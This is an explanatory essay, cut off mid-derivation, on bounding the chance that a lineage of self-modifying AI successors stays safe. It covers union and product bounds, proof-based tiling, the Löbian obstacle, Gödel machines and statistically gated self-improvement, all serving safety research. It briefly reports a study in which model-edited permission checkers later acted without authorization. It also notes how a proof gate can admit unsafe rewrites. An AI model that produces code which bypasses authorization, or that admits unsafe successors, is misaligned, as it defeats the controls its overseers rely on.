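# Chains of trust between AI generations: bounding the chance that every successor stays safe

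## What a chain of successors is, and how small failure chances add up

A self-modifying agent is a computer system that can rewrite its own program or build a different system to take over its work. In either case, the new system is called a successor. A successor can usually do the same, so one agent can start a long sequence of replacements, called a lineage. Whoever launches the first agent will want every system in the lineage to meet some condition, called the safety property, such as never taking a specified catastrophic action or never acting without permission. Vouching for the whole lineage in advance is difficult because the later systems do not exist yet and may be more capable than whoever is vouching for them.

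Theoretical work on this problem is mostly called tiling. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky explains that the name comes from self-modifying agents building successors very similar to themselves, like repeating tiles on a plane. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use the word more broadly, for any property that an agent maintains over time.

### The chocolate problem

The forum writer cousin_it posed a toy version of the problem, by June 2017, in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone asks a computer program X either "Would you like some chocolate?" or "Here is the source code of another program Y. Do you accept it as your successor?" X is a winner if it answers yes to chocolate, every program it accepts answers yes to chocolate, every program that those programs accept does too, and so on without end. Otherwise X is a loser. Accepting chocolate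 represents the safety property.

A program that never needs to improve can win easily by taking the chocolate and turning down every successor. It can also win by accepting only exact copies of its own source code, but then it rejects a harmless successor that differs only in a comment line. If it instead accepts any program that X can prove to be a winner, a result in logic called Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting even itself.

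The definition "a winner takes chocolate and accepts only winners" is somewhat circular. In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor (2025) avoids this by considering every finite chain of programs that starts with a given program and in which each program accepts the next. The starting program is good if every program in every such chain takes the chocolate. Finite chains are enough because a lineage that goes wrong must do so at some particular generation, and a finite chain can reach that generation.

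Both definitions are worst-case, covering every successor that X would accept, whether or not anyone ever offers it. A single bad program among billions that X would accept makes X a loser, even if the chance of that program ever turning up is negligible. With probabilities, we can use a weaker standard based only on how likely the actual lineage is to go wrong. A commenter under Payor's post suggested this relaxation, with a separate failure chance for each generation.

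### Multiplying along the chain

Assume that the starting agent is safe and number its successors 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $A_n$ be the event that successors 1 to $n$ all keep the safety property, with $A_0$ certain. Let $\varepsilon_n$, the per-generation bound, be an upper limit on the chance that generation $n$ loses the property, given that all earlier generations kept it. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. So

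$$\Pr(A_N)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}\Pr(A_n\mid A_{n-1})\;\ge\;\prod_{n=1}^{N}(1-\varepsilon_n).$$

The left-hand side is the survival probability through generation $N$. If the $\varepsilon_n$ are exact failure chances rather than upper limits, the inequality becomes an equality. The chance that the lineage never loses the property is the limit of the survival probability as $N$ grows.

The derivation doesn't assume that generations fail independently, which would be a poor assumption because a successor usually inherits most of its design. The conditional chances account for any dependence, which can greatly change the chance that the lineage fails. Suppose that each of a hundred generations individually has a 1% chance of being unsafe. If that 1% comes entirely from a single flaw they all share, either all of them are unsafe or none are, and the lineage fails with probability 1%. If the failures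 are independent, it fails with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, about 63%. If exactly one of the hundred is sure to be unsafe, and each is equally likely to be the one, the lineage is certain to fail.

The conditional chance of failure differs between these cases. With the common flaw, it is 1% for the first generation and zero afterwards. With independence, it stays at 1%. In the third case, it climbs from 1% to 100%, because if the first ninety-nine generations are safe, the last must be the bad one.

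To multiply the bounds along a chain, each generation's chance of being safe should be conditioned on all earlier generations having been safe. Conditioning on the previous generation alone is not quite enough if the lineage can recover from failures. Suppose each of three generations has at most a 10% chance of failing, given that the one before it was safe. Multiplying gives a 72.9% chance that all three are safe, but the true chance can be as low as 71.9%. This is because generation 2 can be safe even though generation 1 failed. If generation 3 does well in those cases, its chance of being safe given a safe generation 2 is higher than its chance given that both earlier generations were safe. If a lost property never comes back, the two conditions are equivalent, because a safe generation then implies that all earlier ones were safe.

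### Adding up the risk

There is a cruder calculation that is often more useful. A lineage loses its safety property for the first time at exactly one generation, if it loses it at all. The chance that the first loss comes at generation $n$ is at most $\varepsilon_n$. Adding over generations gives

$$\Pr(\text{some generation up to } N \text{ loses the property})\;\le\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\varepsilon_n.$$

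This is a case of the union bound. It still holds if each generation's failure chance is conditioned only on the previous generation being safe, because a first loss at generation $n+1$ requires generation $n$ to be safe and generation $n+1$ to fail. A developer can therefore set a risk budget, the total failure chance allowed for the whole lineage, and divide it among the generations.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves a version of this bound for an agent that keeps proposing replacements for itself, which a selection rule accepts or rejects. A wrong acceptance there means accepting a replacement that is not an improvement, but the sum works the same way for safety. If the chance of a wrong acceptance at call $i$ is below $\delta_i$ for every history that could have led to that call, the chance of any wrong acceptance in the run is at most the sum of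 the $\delta_i$, again even if the calls are not independent. This premise is stricter than the chain rule needs, since it would be enough for the chance to be below $\delta_i$ on average over the safe histories. The stricter premise is more useful in practice, though, because the developer at call $i$ has one particular history, and the bound applies to it.

Lu also counts every call to the selection rule, including those that end in rejection. An example in the same paper shows why. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a certain bad candidate with probability 1/4. If the candidate gets three independent tries, the chance that it gets through at least once is $1-(3/4)^3=37/64$, or about 58%. A per-generation bound therefore has to cover all the tries the lineage allows.

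*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inequality to physical safety violations by robots and stresses how easily its premise fails. The bounds must hold for the process as it adapts, and an estimate from a model that no longer fits the robot or its surroundings cannot provide them. The paper also counts physical risk from rejected trials, recovery and resetting, so this includes damage a robot does while trying an update that is never adopted.

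### When the total stays finite

For a lineage with no last generation, the question is what happens to the infinite product. Suppose every $\varepsilon_n$ is below 1. Then the product is positive exactly when the series is summable, meaning that the infinite list of bounds has a finite total. Two inequalities do nearly all the work:

$$1-\sum\varepsilon_n\;\le\;\prod(1-\varepsilon_n)\;\le\;e^{-\sum\varepsilon_n}.$$

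The right-hand inequality follows from $1-x\le e^{-x}$, and it implies that the product is zero if the sum is infinite. The left-hand inequality is the union bound again. If the sum is finite, the bounds beyond some point in the lineage total less than 1/2, so the product beyond that point is more than 1/2. The finitely many earlier factors are all positive, so the whole product is positive.

If the $\varepsilon_n$ are exact failure chances, a product of zero means that the lineage eventually fails with probability one. If they are only upper limits on those chances, it means that the bound no longer guarantees any chance of lasting safety, though the lineage may still stay safe.

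Positive is also a long way from reassuring. Take $\varepsilon_n=1/(n+1)^2$. The bounds shrink quickly and total about 0.645. Since

$$1-\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}=\frac{n\,(n+2)}{(n+1)^2},$$

nearly everything cancels when the factors multiply together. After $N$ generations the product is $(N+2)/(2(N+1))$, which tends to 1/2. This lineage satisfies the convergence condition perfectly and has even odds of disaster. For a survival probability near one, the sum itself must be small, and the two inequalities say how small: a total of 0.01 guarantees at least 99%, while a total of 1 cannot guarantee more than about 37%.

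*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) requires the error rates to have a finite sum and wrongly states that the system is then "almost surely safe over infinitely many steps". "Almost surely" means with probability one, but a finite sum guarantees with probability one only that finitely many errors ever occur, and one of those could be catastrophic. Elsewhere the paper correctly states that the chance of never accepting an unsafe change is positive.

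Here are four schedules, with each $\varepsilon_n$ taken as the exact failure chance:

| Failure chance at generation $n$ | Sum over a million generations | Survival through a million generations | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001, constant | 1 | about 37% | 0 |
| $0.01/n$ | about 0.144 | about 87% | 0 |
| $1/(n+1)^2$ | about 0.645 | about 50% | 50% |
| $0.01/(n(n+1))$ | about 0.01 | about 99% | about 99% |

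A one-in-a-million chance of failure in each generation is safe over ten generations, but over a million generations the chances add up to 1, and the lineage is more likely than not to have failed.

In the second row, the failure chance falls towards zero, but the sum of $0.01/n$ still grows without limit, though extremely slowly, like a logarithm. A lineage on this schedule would need about $10^{30}$ generations before its survival probability dropped to a half. For any purpose with a realistic end date, this schedule gives a higher survival probability than the third, even though the third has a finite sum. Convergence is needed only for endless lineages. A developer who knows that there will be at most a million generations can hold the bound constant at one in a hundred million per generation and get a survival probability of 99%.

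The sum in the fourth row telescopes because $1/(n(n+1)) = 1/n-1/(n+1)$, so the total through generation $N$ is $0.01\,(1-1/(N+1))$. This total stays below 0.01 however long the lineage runs, and tends to 0.01 as $N$ grows. The first generation takes half of the 0.01. Another schedule with the same limit starts at 0.005 and halves the allowance each generation. By generation 20, the halving schedule allows a failure chance of about one in a hundred million, while the fourth row still allows about one in 42,000. The fourth row's schedule is easier to meet over a long chain, but it also becomes demanding, allowing a failure chance of only one in a hundred trillion at generation one million.

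### Three different numbers

In practice, people use one of three quantities for $\varepsilon_n$, and the three can differ by orders of magnitude.

One is how often successors actually fail. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a test bed where language models repeatedly edited small programs that check permissions. An edited program might save effort by storing a permission decision and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. This was correct under the original rules. After four generations, the researchers added a rule, absent from every earlier test, that made permission also depend on something upstream that the version number did not track. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, all of which had passed the full initial tests, 22 now acted without authorization. The unedited programs all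 stayed correct, as did those that another model, Qwen3 Coder, had edited.

The figure of 22 in 24 describes lineages after four rounds of editing, given a rule change that the researchers chose. It is not a per-generation bound, and it does not measure how often such a change would occur in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish "safe throughout" from "safe now", since later edits can repair a program. The survival probability is the chance that a lineage is safe throughout, so a lineage that failed at generation 4 and recovered at generation 5 has not survived.

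The error rate of a gate is something else. A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed successor, and a false acceptance is its acceptance of one that it should have rejected. Scrivens defines the false-acceptance rate as the chance that the gate accepts, given that the proposal is unsafe. To get the chance of admitting an unsafe successor, one has to multiply:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe and accepted})=\Pr(\text{unsafe})\times\Pr(\text{accepted}\mid\text{unsafe}).$$

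If 2% of proposals are unsafe and the gate lets through 5% of the unsafe ones, each proposal has a 0.1% chance of installing an unsafe successor. Scrivens gives an example with a total false-acceptance budget of 1.0 over a million steps. Spread evenly, this is the one-in-a-million schedule from the table. The chance of no false acceptance is then about 37% if every proposal is unsafe, and about 98% if only 2% are. Leaving out the share of unsafe proposals is a legitimate way to be cautious, but it can greatly lower the estimated chance of avoiding a false acceptance.

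Retries complicate this. Suppose the lineage keeps generating proposals until one passes. As before, 2% of proposals are unsafe and the gate accepts 5% of those. If it also accepts half of the safe proposals, about 0.2% of accepted successors are unsafe. If it accepts only 1% of the safe proposals, that share rises to about 9%, even though the false-acceptance rate is unchanged. The gate now handles about 93 proposals for each one it accepts, and each proposal has a 0.1% chance of being both unsafe and accepted, which is why Lu counts calls rather than successors.

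Even when done correctly, the multiplication gives the chance of admitting an unsafe system, which is different from the chance of harm. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish between these two. For example, a robot controller with a dangerous flaw may never encounter the situation that triggers it.

The remaining quantity is the agent's or its developer's degree of belief that the next successor will keep the property. The chain rule and the union bound apply to consistent beliefs as they do to frequencies, but the result is then also a belief. An agent that assigns each successor a failure chance from the fourth schedule will be 99% confident in its lineage. Whether 99% of such lineages would survive depends on whether that confidence is accurate, which is the doubt Payor raised in reply to the commenter. The permission-checking programs show how much belief and frequency can differ. Each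 had passed every test in the initial suite, so someone who had seen only those results could reasonably have put the chance of failure close to zero.

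## The view that every step needs a proof

Requiring a proof at every step is meant to stop the risk from growing with the number of generations, not just to make each chance of failure smaller. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued for this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). He wanted no significant part of the total chance of catastrophe to come from a new, independent risk at each self-modification. Mathematical proof appealed to him because its errors don't accumulate in that way.

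### One risk shared by every generation

A proof begins with axioms, which it takes for granted, and proceeds by rules of inference that never lead from truths to a falsehood. If the axioms are true, then so is every theorem, whether its proof has ten lines or ten million. Suppose each generation installs a successor only after proving, from the same axioms, that the successor is safe. An unsafe successor can then get in only if the axioms are false, so

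$$\Pr(\text{some generation is unsafe})\;\le\;\Pr(\text{the axioms are false}),$$

however many generations there are.

False axioms would be a single shared flaw, like the one in the earlier hundred-generation example. If there is a 0.1% chance that the axioms are false, the chance that the lineage fails is still at most 0.1% after a billion generations. If each generation instead had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failing, that chance would be about 63%.

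The bound holds even though a false axiom may do no harm for the first half-billion generations and then lead to a disaster. The chances of a first loss at each generation add up to at most 0.001 however they are spread, so nobody has to make them shrink on a schedule. A developer who expects fewer than about a million generations would do better with an independent one-in-a-billion risk at each generation, if it were really available, because that risk takes about a million generations to reach 0.001.

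The bound depends on the axioms staying the same. A generation that adopts a new axiom adds the chance that the axiom is false to the total risk, so a lineage that keeps adopting axioms again has a risk budget to manage. A proof checker or memory chip with a small chance of error at each step creates the same problem. Over a billion steps, that chance has to be below one in a trillion per step to add less than 0.001 to the total risk.

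The axioms also have to be true. This is a stronger condition than consistency, which requires only that they never prove a contradiction. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes an earlier version of the argument, which Yudkowsky posted to a mailing list in 2005. There he assumed only consistency and concluded that a proof of ten thousand steps is then as reliable as a proof of ten. By 2013 he was correctly assuming that the axioms are true.

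A consistent theory can still prove false statements. Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. If it is, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory is consistent but has a false theorem. An agent relying on a theory like this could prove that a dangerous successor is safe.

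Yudkowsky wanted proofs about an AI's changes to itself, a narrower goal than proving how it will act in the messy outside world, which may seem hopeless. Self-modification happens, at least at first, inside a computer chip, which is highly deterministic. In the 2005 comment he gave the example of processor designs. No known algorithm could prove one correct unaided within the age of the universe, but a machine can verify the whole proof if people choose the intermediate results. He hoped that an AI that could reason as well as a human mathematician could prove its own rewrites correct in the same way. MIRI suggests that only the top control layer of an early system might need to be simple enough for proofs of correctness, and reads Yudkowsky as wanting proofs about an AI's internal structure rather than its behaviour in the physical world.

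He ruled out statistical testing for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as a change to the code that represents or interprets the agent's goals. An evolutionary algorithm that keeps whichever program scores best on average over a set of problems can tolerate a few bad programs, but a lineage of AIs that loses its goals might not recover them.

MIRI concluded, "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work." The shared-axiom argument doesn't support a claim that strong, because it shows that proof from true axioms would keep the risk from accumulating but doesn't show that nothing else could. Yudkowsky was more cautious in 2013, writing that something like mathematical reasoning may be appropriate for certain types of self-modification at some stages of development. MIRI also grants that a formal specification may leave out something that matters and that a complex proof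 may contain a mistake, so even a proved system carries some risk.

### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already designed an agent along these lines. A Gödel machine starts with a proof searcher and a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also define a utility function, a formula for how well things are going. A program can contain a full description of itself without vicious circularity, just as a program can print its own source code.

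The proof searcher tries out small programs that build proofs. They can add to a proof only by fixed instructions, such as quoting an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they can't slip in an invalid step. One instruction reads part of the machine's memory and records the contents as a theorem, which lets the machine reason from what it has observed. Alongside the proof, these programs also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software. The machine is looking for a theorem of the form

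$$u(\text{switch to the replacement at time } t)\;>\;u(\text{do not switch at time } t),$$

where $u$ is the utility. Once it has one, it runs the replacement, which may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side, the utility of not switching, already includes any better replacement that the machine would find later, because a machine that doesn't switch goes on searching. Schmidhuber concludes that a rewrite that passes is globally optimal, in the sense that running it now is better than waiting for another. The left-hand side includes the effects of all the further rewrites that the replacement will make, so one proof covers the rest of the lineage.

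Schmidhuber derives this result from the assumption that the axioms are consistent. But the result requires the theorem about utility to be true, and a consistent system can prove false theorems.

A rewrite can also be provably useful without being safe. In the standard version, $u$ is the machine's expected reward. Suppose a rewrite has a 1% chance of destroying the machine, which would end its reward, and otherwise doubles the reward. The expected reward is then 1.98 times what it was, so the machine can prove the rewrite useful and go ahead. After a hundred such rewrites with independent risks, the chance that the machine has survived is only about 37%, even if every proof was correct. The shared-axiom argument works when each proof shows that the successor keeps the safety property, but not when the proof shows only that the rewrite raises expected reward. Schmidhuber allows other utility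 functions, including ones based on the worst case, so a designer could build the safety property into $u$.

The machine has to pass up every improvement that it cannot prove, because its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time. Time is a serious constraint because the initial searcher gives each proof-building program a share of its running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. In a language with ten instructions, a program of fifty instructions gets about $10^{-50}$ of the time. Schmidhuber proves that this search is within a constant factor of the fastest method, but the constant in this example is about $10^{50}$. He expects the machine to rewrite its initial searcher to improve it.

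As an easy case, he suggests a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher run twice as fast. A faster searcher helps mostly by finding later rewrites sooner, which is good only if those rewrites are improvements. The machine has reason to expect that they will be, because it will have proved that they are. But this requires it to infer "this is true" from "my proof searcher will prove this", and that inference is the hard part.

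### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own proofs

The paper that Yudkowsky's post announced, written with Marcello Herreshoff, is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the inference in a much simpler agent. This agent has a goal $G$, which could be that no catastrophe ever happens, and a theory $T$, which could be Peano arithmetic with some axioms about the agent's surroundings. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. The agent follows one rule, which is to take an action $b$ only if it has found a proof in $T$ that taking $b$ achieves the goal:

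$$\text{the agent takes } b\;\Rightarrow\;\Box(b\to G).$$

Building a successor is an action too, so the agent needs a proof that building it achieves $G$. Suppose the successor follows the same rule with the same $T$. The agent could try to work out everything that the successor will do and check each action. But it usually wants a successor because the successor will be more capable, or will face situations that the agent can't foresee, and then it has to reason in general terms. It can reason as follows:

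1. Whatever action $b$ the successor takes, it will have found a proof in $T$ that $b$ achieves $G$.
2. So $\Box(b\to G)$ holds for that action.
3. So $b$ achieves $G$.

The agent can prove the first two steps by reading the successor's code. The third requires it to believe that if $T$ proves something, then it is true:

$$\Box\varphi\to\varphi\quad\text{for every statement }\varphi.$$

This is the soundness schema for $T$, with one instance for each statement $\varphi$. A person who trusts $T$ will accept every instance, but the agent has to prove each one in $T$.

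Löb's theorem blocks this. It states that $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ ("if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ holds") only when $T$ already proves $\varphi$.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, and add "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, since otherwise $\varphi$ would be true. But if $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, then adding "$\varphi$ is false" to it causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. Therefore "$\varphi$ is false" contradicts $T$, and $T$ proves $\varphi$.

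Let $\varphi$ be the statement that action $b$ achieves $G$. The agent can trust the successor's proof about $b$ only if $T$ proves directly that $b$ achieves $G$. The agent would need such a proof for every action the successor might take, which reasoning in general terms was meant to avoid. If $T$ proved the whole schema, it would prove every statement, including $0=1$, so its proofs would be worthless.

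This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent cannot approve a successor that uses the agent's own rule and theory, even though the successor's actions will achieve $G$ if $T$ is true. This is more serious than some safe successors having no proof of safety, because an agent could tolerate rejecting a few exotic designs.

### Trust that runs out

The agent can still trust a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. Let $T+0$ be $T$. Let $T+1$ be $T$ together with the soundness schema for $T$, let $T+2$ be $T+1$ together with the soundness schema for $T+1$, and so on. No consistent theory in this sequence proves its own soundness schema, but each theory after $T+0$ contains the schema for the one before it.

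An agent using $T+5$ can therefore complete the third step for a successor using $T+4$. It doesn't need to inspect later generations, because the $T+4$ agent will build something only after proving that building it achieves $G$, and the $T+5$ agent trusts that proof. The $T+4$ agent can in turn approve a successor using $T+3$. The fifth successor uses plain $T$. It can still act, but it cannot approve any further successor by this kind of general reasoning.

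Moving to stronger theories in the sequence doesn't add to the shared risk. If everything $T$ proves is true, then the soundness schema for $T$ is true, so everything $T+1$ proves is true, and the same argument applies to each later theory. If the chance that $T$ has a false theorem is 0.001, the chance that any theory in the sequence has one is also 0.001.

The levels eventually run out because each generation must use a lower one than the last. A developer could start at $T+1{,}000{,}000{,}000$ and get a billion generations, or start with all the theories $T+n$ combined. An agent using this combination can trust a successor at any level $n$, but it has to pick one, and only finitely many levels lie below it. Extending the levels further into the infinite doesn't help, because mathematicians index such extensions by the ordinal numbers, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

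Even if the chain can last a billion generations, each successor has to reason in a weaker theory than its parent, which is a strange requirement for a line of improving systems. An agent can also use up its supply of weaker theories without building a successor. If it plans to think about a question tomorrow and act on what it proves, it has to trust those future proofs today, just as it would have to trust a successor's.

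Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they describe the underlying puzzles as only partly addressed. Their results extend to deterministic environments that the agent knows only in part and, very crudely, to probabilistic ones. Among the remaining difficulties, Yudkowsky notes that new evidence can lower a probability, whereas a theorem stays a theorem whatever else the agent learns. He also notes that accepting any action that provably achieves the goal is too weak a rule, because it doesn't favour better actions over worse ones, but an agent with limited computing power can't find the best possible action. He considers Schmidhuber's rule for switching underspecified. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not stop agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show such agents approving their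 successors.

Some readers doubted that this work was relevant to real AI. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post guessed that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on one of them would almost certainly be wasted. Yudkowsky agreed that a realistic system would look very different. He compared the paper to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a working chess computer, he argued, but someone who can't give even that is confused about the problem. He also thought that a formal model is useful because people can state exactly what it fails to do.

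The Löbian obstacle partly supports him. It applies to any agent that approves successors by general proofs in a theory it shares with them, regardless of the rest of its design. It doesn't show that anyone will build such an agent, and it has little bearing on a developer who relies on tests.

### Proving that a proof will come

*Working through a small tiling result* avoids the descent by changing what the agent has to prove. It uses the chocolate problem, with "good" in place of "winner":

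$$\text{good}(X)\;\leftrightarrow\;X\text{ takes chocolate, and for every }Y,\ \big(X\text{ accepts }Y\to\text{good}(Y)\big).$$

The obvious bot takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ whenever $T$ proves that $Y$ is good. If we put this rule into the definition, the bot is good exactly when, for every $Y$,

$$\Box\,\text{good}(Y)\to\text{good}(Y).$$

This is the soundness schema for statements about goodness. Let $Y$ be a program that refuses chocolate. $T$ can prove that $Y$ is not good, so for this $Y$ the formula amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent. If $T$ is consistent, it can't prove that claim, so the bot does not accept itself.

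Payor replaces "good" with a property that is easier to prove. I will write it as good*:

$$\text{good*}(X)\;\leftrightarrow\;X\text{ takes chocolate, and for every }Y,\ \big(X\text{ accepts }Y\to\Box\,\text{good*}(Y)\big).$$

The new definition requires each accepted successor to be *provably* good*, where the old one required it to be good. The new bot takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ whenever $T$ proves good*$(Y)$. To find out whether it accepts itself, put its rule into the new definition. It is good* exactly when, for every $Y$,

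$$\Box\,\text{good*}(Y)\to\Box\,\text{good*}(Y).$$

Both sides are the same, so $T$ proves this immediately. The bot is provably good* and accepts itself, and every generation uses the same theory. The bot has proved that whenever it accepts a successor, a proof of good* will exist for that successor, but it has not proved in advance that all later successors will be safe.

The definition of good* mentions good*, but only inside a statement about what $T$ proves. A standard construction in logic allows this, much as a program can refer to its own source code. $T$ proves that any two properties fitting the definition always agree. If $T$ proves that they agree, then the same programs are provably good* under both, and the definition makes them agree. $T$ can prove this whole conditional, so Löb's theorem gives the result. A commenter had worried that many different properties might fit the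 definition, in which case bots built on different versions would distrust each other, but he later withdrew the objection because of this argument.

Payor shows that the new bot accepts the old bot and every successor that the old bot would accept. The old bot accepts neither itself nor the new bot, for the same reason in both cases.

The construction still depends on $T$ being sound. The new bot accepts its first successor because $T$ proves that the successor is good*. To conclude that the successor really is good*, and so takes the chocolate, one has to believe what $T$ proves. The same is true for every later successor. The person who launches the bot makes this inference, which the bot never does, and relies on a single assumption about $T$ for the whole lineage. If that assumption has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the lineage's chance of failure is at most 0.001, however long it runs.

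The assumption fails for Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This enlarged theory is consistent, but it wrongly proves that it is inconsistent. Since an inconsistent theory proves everything, it also proves that it proves good*$(Y)$ for every $Y$. The condition on successors then becomes trivial, and any program that takes chocolate counts as good*. A bot using this theory would accept a program that takes chocolate itself but accepts any program as its successor, including one that refuses chocolate. The first successor would therefore be fine, but the second may not be.

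Good* may not be enough for an agent that chooses its actions by their consequences. Suppose the agent wants every generation to take chocolate, and it has proved that $Y$ is good*. It then knows that $Y$ takes chocolate and that $Y$'s successors will come with proofs. But unless it trusts those proofs, it cannot conclude that the successors will take chocolate. Payor's bot avoids this problem because its designer made good* its standard for acceptance. Whether this counts as trust or as doing without trust is partly a matter of definition. Either way, the bot is safe to launch for a designer who believes in $T$.

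The new bot still turns down some successors that it should accept. Payor's example takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ if $T$ proves *that a proof exists* that $Y$ is good*. If $T$ is sound, then a proof that a proof exists means that there really is one, so this program accepts exactly the same successors as the new bot. But to show that the program is good*, $T$ would have to prove, for every $Y$,

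$$\Box\Box\,\text{good*}(Y)\to\Box\,\text{good*}(Y).$$

Suppose again that $Y$ refuses chocolate. The formula then becomes "if $T$ proves that $T$ is inconsistent, then $T$ is inconsistent." By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this only if it also proves its own inconsistency, which a sound theory never does. So the new bot rejects a program that would behave just as it does.

Payor tentatively attributes the construction's success to the length of proofs. The old bot needs one proof of fixed length that later proofs of any length can be trusted, while the new bot only has to show that some proof will exist each time a successor turns up. He calls the method brittle because it relies on adding one layer of provability just before the successor does its own proof search, and another layer in the successor's rule breaks it. An agent using $T+1$ could prove the missing formula, since it can assume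 that whatever $T$ proves is true, but that brings back the ladder of theories, which has a limited number of rungs.

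## The view that a shrinking series of error bounds is enough

A commenter replying to *Working through a small tiling result* suggested a separate failure chance, $\varepsilon_n$, for each generation. An agent would have to prove that its successor takes the chocolate with a chance above $1-\varepsilon_n$ if its predecessor did. The $\varepsilon_n$ would shrink fast enough that the product of all the factors $1-\varepsilon_n$ is still almost one. The commenter thought many people might accept a chance of doom that was provably low enough, even if not provably zero.

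### Proving a chance instead of a certainty

Each generation still needs a proof under this proposal, but the proof only has to show that the chance of the successor causing a catastrophe is below some bound, such as one in a thousand. Unlike a claim that the successor will never cause a catastrophe, this weaker claim can be true even if the successor does cause one. So an unsafe successor can be accepted even if the axioms are true and nobody has made a mistake.

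The total risk now has two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{some generation fails})\;\le\;\Pr(\text{the axioms are false})+\sum_n\varepsilon_n.$$

The chance that the axioms are false is added to the bound once, while each generation adds its own $\varepsilon_n$. If that chance is 0.1% and the series sums to 1%, the chance that any successor is unsafe is at most 1.1%. Accepting some error at each generation lets a developer approve successors that nobody knows how to prove safe. Proving that a large neural network is safe on every input may be infeasible, but testing it on a random sample of inputs can give a bound on how often it fails.

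Proving anything about a chance also requires an axiom about where the chance comes from, for example that the test cases are a random sample of the situations the successor will face. That is a claim about the world, and it is much easier to get wrong than the axioms of arithmetic.

The proposal doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle by itself. Löb's theorem blocks an agent from inferring "the chance is below $\varepsilon$" from "my successor will prove that the chance is below $\varepsilon$", just as it blocks the corresponding inference about certainties. (Armstrong's observation that probabilistic agents escape the theorem concerned agents whose beliefs are themselves probabilities, not agents that prove theorems about probabilities.) But the agents don't need this inference if each proof concerns only the next generation's chocolate. Someone outside the lineage who trusts the theory can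 then add up the bounds.

### Spending a risk budget on tests

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine installs a rewrite only after proving it useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a statistical test in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Their machine tests one candidate at a time to replace the incumbent, the version now in use. Each version has a true average score between 0 and 1 on a fixed distribution of tasks. The machine makes a false commitment when it installs a candidate whose true average is no higher than the incumbent's.

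The developer chooses a risk budget $\delta$, such as 0.05, for the chance of ever making a false commitment, and sets aside a part $\alpha_k$ of it for the $k$-th test. One suitable schedule is $\alpha_k=\delta/(k(k+1))$, which has the same telescoping form as the safest schedule in the earlier table and adds up to $\delta$. Each test then goes as follows:

1. Freeze the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the method of drawing test cases.
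2. Reserve $\alpha_k$ before seeing any results.
3. Draw fresh test cases, run both versions on each one, and record the difference in score, $X_i$.
4. Install the candidate if the evidence for it reaches $1/\alpha_k$. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

The evidence in the last step works like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with one dollar and, before each test case, bets a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of her money on the candidate. After $n$ cases she has

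$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i).$$

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the differences average zero or less, so she can't expect to make money however long she plays. Suppose she stops as soon as she has $1/\alpha_k$ dollars, and let $p$ be the chance that she ever reaches that amount. Her expected money is at least $p/\alpha_k$, because she has at least $1/\alpha_k$ dollars with probability $p$. It is also at most one dollar, since the game is not in her favour. So $p$ is at most $\alpha_k$. This result is called Ville's inequality, and it lets the developer look at the evidence after every case and stop early without invalidating the guarantee.

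With a budget of 0.05, the first test has an allowance of 0.025, and the gambler must reach 40 dollars. If she bets a fifth of her money each time and the candidate wins every case by a full point, this takes 21 cases. The tenth test has an allowance of about 0.00045, so she must reach 2,200 dollars, but this takes only 43 cases because her money grows exponentially. A shrinking allowance therefore adds few cases when a candidate is much better than the incumbent.

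### Why the budget holds

Let $H_k$ be the event that the $k$-th candidate is not an improvement, and $A_k$ the event that the gate accepts it. Let $\mathcal{G}_k$ be the history up to the start of the test, including both frozen versions and the allowance. This history already determines whether $H_k$ holds, since the two versions have some true difference in score even though nobody knows it. Ville's inequality says that when $H_k$ holds, $\Pr(A_k\mid\mathcal{G}_k)\le\alpha_k$. Write $\mathbf{1}_{H_k}$ for the number that is 1 when $H_k$ holds and 0 otherwise. Then

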